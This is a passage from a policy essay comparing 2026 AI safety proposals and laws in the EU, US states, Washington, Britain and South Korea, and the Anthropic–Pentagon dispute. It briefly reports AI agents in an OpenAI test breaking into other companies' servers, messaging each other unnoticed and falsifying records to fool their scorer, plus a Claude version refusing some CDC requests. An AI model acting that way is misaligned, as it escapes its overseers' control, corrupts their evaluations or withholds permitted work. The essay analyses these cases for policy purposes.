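Anthropic has quickly expanded what it asks of governments. In June 2026, the company asked Congress to require independent safety tests and let the government block or delay dangerous deployments, according to Quartz (2026). The rules would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations by developers that earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. Amodei's September essay added a proposal for embedded evaluators, which Anthropic accepted voluntarily and asked governments to require of its rivals. The essay also called for limits on the pace of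 progress but didn't specify a method.

By November, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block training as well as release. Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) sets out the details. Companies would have to assess the risks of a frontier model whenever they started to train it or use it internally. If the model's abilities passed a threshold without matching safeguards, a qualified agency could stop the training or use, even if no disaster was imminent. Parekh describes this as close to a licence to train. Amodei also asks for a defined administrative process, so that officials cannot make such decisions arbitrarily or in secret.

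Microsoft released its plan on 8 December. Smith (2026), in *AI safety can't wait*, writes that AI systems defied instructions in 2026 and that technology is moving faster than society's ability to keep people safe. According to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says 'AI is slipping beyond our control', seeks a safety law*, Smith wants Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027 that would let the government test frontier models and halt dangerous releases. Under the plan, cloud providers would have to know which customers were using AI models. Private companies could not build AI applications designed to break encryption, or let AI improve itself with unlimited computing power and no meaningful human oversight.

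| Proposal (2026) | What companies would have to do | What the government could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September | Admit embedded evaluators and keep to common limits on pace | Method left open |
| Amodei, November | Assess risks, accept tests and evaluators, wait before using a new model to improve the next | Training and release |
| OpenAI, November | Agree with other labs on limits and prove safeguards at each threshold | No government role named |
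| Smith, December | Accept government tests before release and identify cloud customers | Release, and two banned uses at any stage |

The power to halt releases, which is central to Microsoft's plan, would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Under Amodei's November plan, OpenAI would have had to assess the model before using it internally, and embedded evaluators might have seen the warnings in May and June, though they might also have missed them, as OpenAI's staff did. Smith would exempt open-weight models to spare smaller developers rules they cannot meet, even though anyone can download these models and nobody can then recall them.

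OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* is the least binding of the four. It proposes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, measured partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Altman and Brockman do not say where that limit should be or who would check that labs stay within it. They accept that competition puts careful labs at a disadvantage, but they propose no penalty for labs that ignore the limit, even though a penalty would change labs' choices.

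OpenAI had been a little firmer in September. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. A week earlier, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, it had called for national and international standards and shared rules for reporting incidents.

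### Should companies help write the rules?

Karpf distrusts firms that ask to be regulated, even when he believes they are sincere. He grants that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but argues that Amodei supports only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring every rival to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already has. Karpf also thinks Amodei puts business ahead of his concerns, because Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". A Lawfare article about an earlier essay by Amodei recommends similar caution, since he has a large financial stake in the policies he discusses.

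The two-lab game suggests a less suspicious explanation. The threat of a fine, which nobody ends up paying, raises each lab's earnings from 3 to 6, so a selfish lab and a public-spirited one would both ask for it. Companies also want to know what the rules are. "Without rules, businesses can't plan," Smith said in July. He had sounded less interested in legislation in February, when he said that companies already know how to behave well on subjects like child safety and jobs and don't need a law to make them do so (Hersey, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*). Those subjects differ from the ones in his December plan, and the worst break-ins happened in between, but if a company's interest in law depends on events, it can fade again.

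One way to judge such a request is to ask what the company making it would lose. Amodei wants federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. The power to block training would apply to Anthropic's models too. Smith suggested on television that by 2029 or 2030 the most powerful computing might belong in a national laboratory instead of at a company like Microsoft. Neither man's proposals would obviously benefit his company's shareholders. Karpf's claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's request in June that Congress let the government block deployments. His criticism fits the September essay better, because that essay relied heavily on evaluators invited in by companies and on standards that companies would help set.

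Karpf has a stronger case when he objects to letting the industry shape the details. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that the definitions in a law determine whether anyone can enforce it. If Anthropic's June thresholds became law, a developer that earned $400 million from AI and spent $900 million on research would be exempt, however dangerous its model was. Anthropic should not be the one to set these thresholds, even if there are good reasons for them.

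## What do binding rules require today, and are they enforced?

The European Union, California and South Korea have binding rules for AI, and much of what those rules require is human oversight and in-house governance. The EU will require makers of hiring software to let a person override it. California requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. So people who want binding law and people who trust company procedures often want a company to run the same tests, but they disagree about who should check the tests and what should happen to a company that fails or skips them.

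### What the EU demands of human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing, and AI built into products such as medical devices. The maker must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. According to the European Commission, the oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The maker can build safeguards into the product or specify steps for the customer to take. For example, a company that sells hiring software could add a button for rejecting the software's ranking and instruct employers to have a recruiter read every application that the software ranks last.

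The article's strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for policing, border control and asylum. A false match can do the most damage in those settings, as it did in the Detroit arrest.

Employers and other users have their own duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. "Support" could include enough time for each case, which Article 14 does not mention, but neither article sets a minimum. The articles also do not require employers to measure how many errors their reviewers catch, although experiments suggest that reviewers often miss the difficult ones.

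Makers of most systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses will assess their own compliance before selling them. Outside bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and products that already needed outside approval, such as many medical devices. National authorities can investigate afterwards, order a company to withdraw a system, and fine the company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

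According to the European Commission, the Act also requires makers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system that sets out what managers and other staff are responsible for, but the Act does not prescribe a particular form of internal governance.

Many AI agents will fall outside the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The Act has no separate category for agents, so an agent counts as high-risk only if its use does. Paying a manufacturing firm's suppliers is not on the list of high-risk uses, so the firm could probably let its agent send 40,000 euros to a stranger without breaching the human oversight requirement in Article 14. When the Commission prepared the Act, it estimated that 85 per cent of AI systems would face no requirements.

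### Which duties apply now

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed it (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The table shows the current timetable.

| Rules in the AI Act | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
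| Duties of developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot or a deepfake | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Human oversight and other duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
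| The same duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone uses that gained an extra 16 months. The official reason was that the technical standards were late. Data Protection Report (2026) explains that the standards will set out how makers can comply. The reason is fair, because a company can't easily prove that people can "effectively" oversee its product when there is no agreed test.

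But the delay leaves the people these systems judge with less protection. A job applicant rejected by an AI system in 2027 will have to rely mainly on older law, such as the GDPR's limits on decisions made solely by machines. Even after the new dates, the rules will mostly not apply to systems already on the market unless their makers change them significantly.

### What the EU demands of model developers

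Developers of general-purpose models have been under binding duties for longer. The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out the basic ones. A developer must document how it trained and tested a model, and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its limits. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

Developers of the most capable models have heavier duties. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. *Article 55*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires developers to test these models, including by attacking them, and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm to things like public health or security. They must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Commission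 starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control as one of the risks.

Most of the relevant developers have signed the EU's code of practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code's safety chapter as a risk management process that a company runs before each major release. Company safety frameworks use the same process, but the code adds a regulator. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model framework for an imaginary developer, is based mainly on the EU code, with additions from existing company policies and California's law. One document can thus serve as a company's internal policy and as its evidence for both the EU and California. A developer may refuse to sign the code, but then has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way.

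A developer doesn't need the EU's permission to release a model. The European Commission's AI Office can step in after release, or during development if it learns of a problem, and can demand documents and access to the model for testing. The Commission's *Article 93* page adds that the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales of a model, withdraw it or recall it. The law calls these measures "requests", but a company that ignores one can be fined. If a developer offers during talks to fix a problem, the Commission can make that offer legally binding.

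The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, much less than the $20 billion that the company in the earlier example stood to gain by releasing a model too soon. A 3 per cent fine would cancel that gain only if the company's turnover were above about $667 billion. The power to take a model off the European market is therefore the stronger threat for the biggest decisions.

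### The EU's enforcement record

The European Commission has started cautiously. In its guidance on the new powers, it calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

The lawyer Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Developers of the most capable models had to answer extra questions about Article 55. In *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, Mills (2026) instead dates the requests to 1 September and reports more than 30 recipients.

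The break-ins of 2026 were the AI Office's first hard case. Commission officials were already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the office's first requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question is whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

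By early December the Commission had still not opened a formal investigation. Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that it was preparing to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Any fine would come long after the attacks.

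It is also uncertain whether the Act covers them. According to MLex (2026), it exempts research, testing and development of models not yet on the market, but not real-world testing. OpenAI's agents ran on unreleased models in a closed test, which favours the company. But the test reached another company's servers, and Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's development. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, has asked the Commission how it interprets the exemption. If the companies are right that the exemption applies, the EU's main law on AI does not cover the stage of development at which the worst incidents of 2026 happened.

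Reporting has also been patchy. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026). In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident. OpenAI did file a report about a hijacked German wiki, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes it as the first serious-incident report since the Commission gained its powers to fine. Companies evidently take the duty seriously enough to file some reports, but they still decide for themselves which incidents qualify.

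The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or roughly one for each company that received a request. The Office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, which held a special meeting in October on loss-of-control incidents. It has had a secure channel for whistleblowers since November 2025, so an insider could have used it in May or June to report that OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages.

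National authorities, which will enforce most of the rules on human oversight, are further behind. Each member state had until August 2025 to name a single contact point for market surveillance. Yicai reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of one.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, what it does when a model crosses a threshold, how it protects the model's weights and how it governs itself internally. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models inside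 the company, which cover some of the danger before release.

The statute largely lets a company decide what goes in its framework, but the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if the company doesn't follow it. The company can still change the framework, but it has to publish any important change within 30 days and give its reasons. Under this law, Anthropic could probably have dropped its promise to pause, provided it explained why.

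In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the new law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for a model with "High" cyber capabilities. OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. A law that enforces whatever companies write gives them a reason to make fewer and vaguer commitments, because these are easier to comply with.

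Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. No injuries have been reported from the break-in at Hugging Face.

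Another part of the definition might apply. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get round its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and reveals a materially greater catastrophic risk. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified records, but apparently to fool the software that scored them. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this must be reported, so a company that preferred not to report it would have a plausible reason.

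California also provides for registering outside AI auditors, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to hire one. They only have to describe their approach to using outside assessors.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days California allows, and a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that the legislature first passed would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that ban was dropped in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul.

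A $1 million fine would take only 1/20,000 of the gain from a company that made $20 billion by launching early, so these state laws are a weak deterrent. They work mainly by making companies write things down, which gives journalists, customers and courts something to hold them to.

### Washington's secret framework

The federal government has no comparable statute. President Trump's June 2026 executive order created a voluntary review of frontier models before their release. The administration decided to keep the review's framework secret.

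Formally, a company can decline the review and release its model anyway, but in practice the review may constrain companies more than some laws do. Anthropic waited for the government to sign off before it widened access to its most capable model, and the advocacy group ARI says the administration regularly prevents releases. A company that sells to federal agencies, or hopes to, has good reason to cooperate, particularly after the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

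Keeping some of the review's content secret is defensible, because publishing the exact questions used to test for bioweapons knowledge would help people cheat on the test or build a weapon. But that doesn't justify hiding who makes the decision, how long it may take or how a company can appeal. The review gives the government real influence over releases, and without this information nobody else can check how it uses that influence. Developers can't tell whether the government treated them like their rivals, and the public can't tell whether officials let a dangerous model through or held up a safe one because its developer had displeased the president.

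Two Senate bills would have put federal oversight into law. The Democrats Mark Warner and Brian Schatz introduced one of them, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, on 24 September 2026. It would have set up a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and given the government access to new models 45 days before release. Mills reports a maximum penalty of $250,000 per violation per day. A company that released a model without waiting would have owed up to $11.25 million if the board counted this as one violation lasting 45 days. The board would have needed to count many violations, or have some other power over the release, to deter a company with billions at stake.

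The other bill, the AI Kill Switch bill from the Republican John Kennedy, concerns the ability to shut AI systems down. The attack on Hugging Face suggests the limits of requiring such a switch. OpenAI could have stopped that test at any time, but its staff saw no need to. A duty to have a switch does little unless the law also specifies when someone must use it, or lets an outsider order its use.

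Opponents in the Senate blocked both bills. Congress has passed no similar law since, and in December Microsoft was still asking for one.

Congress has also declined to block state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the duties California imposes stand unless a court or Congress overturns them.

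### Britain and South Korea

No British law requires AI developers to let the government test their models. The AI Security Institute, one of the most experienced government testers of AI, examines models before release because companies agree to it. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to bring in binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. It won the election, but by the end of 2025 the government had not published a bill. The *Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration.

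Supporters of a bill point out that a company can withdraw its cooperation whenever a test becomes inconvenient. More than 100 British parliamentarians had backed a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems by December 2025. Opponents worry that companies might launch their models elsewhere first, or give the institute less help once lawyers are involved. The institute's record gives some support to this view, since it has found serious flaws without any power to compel companies. But it still depends on companies to fix the flaws it finds.

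Britain has binding rules on human involvement in automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in making it. Someone who faces such a decision, about a loan for example, can ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. The data protection regulator can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover. These rules protect individuals from particular decisions and have little effect on what a frontier developer trains.

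South Korea has gone further with its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. The act requires companies that supply "high-impact" AI, for uses such as health care, hiring and loans, to arrange human oversight, a risk management plan and protection for users. Developers of the largest models, trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, must identify and reduce risks throughout each model's life and report the results to the science ministry.

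Under the Korean act, the ministry can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is trivial for a large developer, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any fines. The act therefore relies on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the ministry, which may work better for Korean firms than for foreign ones.

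### Who checks, and what follows a failure

| Rules | What companies must do | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Make human oversight possible and assign trained people to it | Usually the maker first, then national authorities | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Can order withdrawal or recall |
| EU, most capable models | Test, reduce risks, secure the model, report incidents | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Can restrict, withdraw or recall, but no approval needed beforehand |
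| California | Publish a framework and follow it, report incidents within 15 days | Attorney general, with reports to the emergency office | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York (from January 2027) | Much the same, with 72 hours to report | Office in the financial regulator, attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | None |
| US executive order | Nothing, since the review is voluntary | Federal government | None known | Unclear, because the framework is secret |
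| Britain, automated decisions | Offer human intervention on request | Data protection regulator | £17.5 million or 4% of turnover | None over models, but can stop unlawful use of personal data |
| South Korea | Arrange human oversight, manage the risks of the largest models | Science ministry | 30 million won | Can order a company to stop a violation |

Apart from the duties to report to the state, the second column contains little that a careful developer or a well-run hospital wouldn't already do. Company self-governance and binding law therefore differ less in daily practice than they seem to.

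They differ in the other columns. California mostly reads what companies send it, so a developer that misjudges its own model will send an honest but mistaken report. The EU's AI Office can demand access to the model and test it. This matters because OpenAI's own staff did not understand what their agents were doing in June, so honest reports from them would not have revealed it. It is unclear whether the 36 people at the AI Office could have done better.

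None of the laws in the table requires a frontier developer to get official approval before releasing a model. The closest thing is the American review, which is voluntary and secret.

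## What could go wrong with government regulation?

An agency that can block dangerous AI models can also block a safe one or approve a dangerous one. Many opponents of binding rules argue that governments would regulate AI badly or use the power for other purposes, not that AI companies deserve trust. Some of their objections apply to any law that officials enforce, and others only to laws with a particular design.

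### Can officials keep up?

David Collingridge described the basic difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can easily change it but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Officials also get much of their information from the companies they regulate. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the agency about new flight-control software that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The agency had decades of experience with aircraft, whereas the EU's AI Office started enforcing its rules with 36 people in its evaluation unit.

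Defenders of regulation can reply that the aviation agency then grounded the plane for 20 months, which Boeing had not done after the first crash. Britain's AI Security Institute has also shown that a government can find serious flaws if it pays for good testers. A lack of expertise is a problem for every rule that depends on officials' judgment, but legislators can reduce it by raising officials' salaries and giving them a legal right to inspect models. An AI agency would need that expertise early, because nobody can withdraw a model from use once its weights are on the internet.

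Numerical thresholds go out of date even if the regulator is excellent. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today will take an eighth of that, or 1.25 × 10²⁵, in two years. That is far below California's threshold, and about three months later it would drop below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The European Commission can adjust its threshold without a new law, while California's legislature has to amend the statute to change its own. This is a reason to let an agency update the thresholds, though that gives the agency more discretion.

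### Rules that suit the largest companies

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain the regulation they want. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions to each established company but cost each customer a few dollars, so the companies lobby for it and the customers don't notice. Compliance costs can also keep out competitors, without any lobbying. Paperwork that costs $5 million a year takes 1 per cent of revenue at a company with annual revenue of $500 million, and half at one with $10 million.

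Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, provides some evidence that regulation can favour the largest firms. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) followed more than 27,000 websites and the outside firms that supplied them with tools such as advertising and analytics. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15 per cent fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They tended to keep the biggest, including Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17 per cent. Most of the change had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

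How much regulation harms competition depends mostly on how the law is designed. Legislators can exempt small companies, as California does, but the law may then miss a small company with a dangerous model. Companies' influence over the drafting is harder to avoid, and it doesn't always lead to strict rules. In 2023, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act while Sam Altman was publicly calling for regulation. The following year, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed a California bill stricter than the one the state later passed, and the governor vetoed it. This kind of capture threatens any binding rule, but it is a weak argument for self-governance because a company can rewrite its own safety framework without lobbying anyone.

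### What delay costs

Sam Peltzman made the classic case against strict approval rules in 1973. He studied a 1962 American law that required drug makers to prove that a new drug worked before they could sell it. After the law passed, the number of new drugs each year fell by more than half, and he found little sign that the remaining ones were better. Critics reply that the number also fell in countries without such a law, so the law caused only part of the fall.

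Delay can do similar harm with AI. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than two radiologists without it. If a country that screens a million women a year delayed such a tool by another year, about 1,400 women would learn of their cancer later or not at all.

Whether a review before release is worth the wait depends on what it prevents. It pays if

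*p* × *r* × *h* > *b* × *t*,

where *p* is the chance that the product would cause a disaster, *r* is the share of such disasters that the review prevents, *h* is the damage, *b* is the benefit that the public loses for each month of waiting and *t* is the number of months. Take the earlier model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. A review that prevents half of such disasters saves $25 billion on average. If the model would bring the public $3 billion a month, a three-month wait costs $9 billion and is clearly worth it. But if the agency is so short of staff that it prevents only a tenth of the disasters, the review saves $5 billion and does more harm than good.

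By the same calculation, a three-month wait is almost never worthwhile for a payment agent that could at worst lose its customers $50 million. The losses from delay are therefore a good reason not to make every AI product wait for approval, but they do little to justify skipping tests of the few models that could cause a catastrophe.

Companies may also satisfy the wording of a rule while ignoring its purpose. Nouwens and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, examined the pop-up notices that ask visitors to accept tracking on 680 British websites. Only 11.8 per cent of the notices met what the researchers took to be the law's minimum requirements. An AI law could fail in the same way if it requires companies to submit documents but nobody tests whether they are true. Having inspectors run their own tests would make such evasion harder, but it would cost money and take time.

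### The race with China

US Vice President JD Vance told other governments in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Secretary Pete Hegseth went further in the 9 January AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the US Defense Department now calls itself, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted the department to use the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and he set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

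Regulation could greatly reduce any American lead in AI. If Amodei is right that American labs are 6 to 12 months ahead, a law that made them wait 90 days once a year would eliminate that lead in two to four years, provided Chinese developers kept their current pace. Chinese developers might slow down too, because they learn partly from American models and published methods. China also has binding rules. Since August 2023, companies there have had to register chatbots and assess their security before offering them to the public, although the authorities care most about political content.

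There is better evidence that regulation delays products than that it leads companies to move their laboratories. In July 2024, Meta said it would not offer its next image-capable model in the EU because it found European regulation unpredictable, a decision that did not require moving any research. The AI Act covers models sold in the EU wherever companies train them, so a developer can avoid it only by giving up European customers, not by relocating.

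The objection that regulation would erode the United States' lead in AI is strongest against a national limit on training, which a lab abroad can ignore. It is much weaker against a duty to report incidents, which barely slows anyone down. A duty to protect model weights from theft would help the United States keep its lead.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

American regulators used to have some protection from the president. Congress put the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and dozens of other agencies under boards whose members the president could dismiss only for a reason such as neglect of duty. Trump dismissed many members anyway, including FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter, who sued. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her six to three and overturned a precedent from 1935.

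The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the Court's reasoning, which matters for any future AI agency. The Constitution gives "the executive power" to one president. Officials who exercise that power act for him, so he must be able to remove them at will. The Court counts three activities as executive: issuing binding rules for private parties, deciding cases against them within the agency, and suing them in federal court.

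An agency that could fine a developer or block a model would do at least one of these things, so Congress probably could not protect the agency's leaders from dismissal. The Court formally decided only the FTC's case. On the same day, it let the governors of the Federal Reserve keep their protection because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would not have. The Court also left open whether the president can directly dismiss more junior officials appointed by an agency's head.

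Chief Justice John Roberts defended the result as democratic, writing that removal keeps officials "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*). People who want the public to decide about AI should take this argument seriously, because voters can't remove an independent commissioner. Slaughter had told NPR that it was vital for the Court to preserve the agency's independence, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The three dissenting justices argued that the decision upset more than a century of practice and that the Constitution does not mention removal.

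Elections are a poor check on government decisions about single companies. A president could dismiss an official for blocking a donor's AI model, or order the official to delay a critic's model, and few voters would hear of it. The secrecy of the current federal review makes such favouritism even harder to detect.

Congress can still make abuse harder. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority, before a commission acts. On a commission of five with a three-to-two party split, a rule requiring four votes would give the minority party a veto. But the president can now dismiss the minority's members and leave their seats empty, and the commission would then have too few members to act. Such rules could protect a company from an unfair order, but they couldn't make a reluctant agency stop a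 dangerous model.

To withstand political pressure, a law would need enforcers whom the president doesn't control. California's attorney general answers to the state's voters, and victims can sue a company without anyone's permission. Political control is therefore a serious objection to a law that relies on the discretion of one federal agency, but a weaker one to a law that states its duties precisely and lets several parties enforce them. No design removes politics entirely. The EU's AI Office, for example, is part of the European Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States.

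### When the government is the user

The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War raises a harder problem, because the government wanted to remove a safeguard from a product it used itself. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while those limits were in force, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

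In his January strategy, Hegseth called for "any lawful use" terms in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government make companies supply what is needed for national defence.

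Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, called these threats contradictory, since one treats Claude as a danger and the other as essential. He wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to defence but that current AI was too unreliable to select and attack targets without a person, and he offered to help improve it. On surveillance, he objected to the law itself, which lets the government buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI can combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

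The department argues that elected leaders should decide how the military uses AI, because they answer for a war and Anthropic's shareholders don't. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in court, says a company may decline the military's business but can't become embedded in its systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. An officer in the middle of an attack could hardly wait for that. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) denied that Anthropic wanted any part in operational decisions and said the two limits concerned general areas of use.

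A contract that allows "any lawful use" sets few limits on either subject, because little law covers them. The main American rule on human judgment in autonomous weapons is the department's own directive, which its leaders can change. If the law is a contract's only limit and the customer writes the relevant rules, the customer largely sets its own limits.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed.

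On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, although the department's regulations assigned the risk assessment to its intelligence chief. The memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but the company cannot access a model once the department has installed it. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

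The appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law on 25 September, two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. He meant that the model could do this without anyone at Anthropic interfering. That is a reasonable fear, and in 2025 a commercial version of Claude did refuse some requests from the Centers for Disease Control. But at the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and that description fits every rival model too. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than the others. If unpredictability and a lack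 of trust are enough to justify a designation, a secretary could exclude almost any AI company he had fallen out with.

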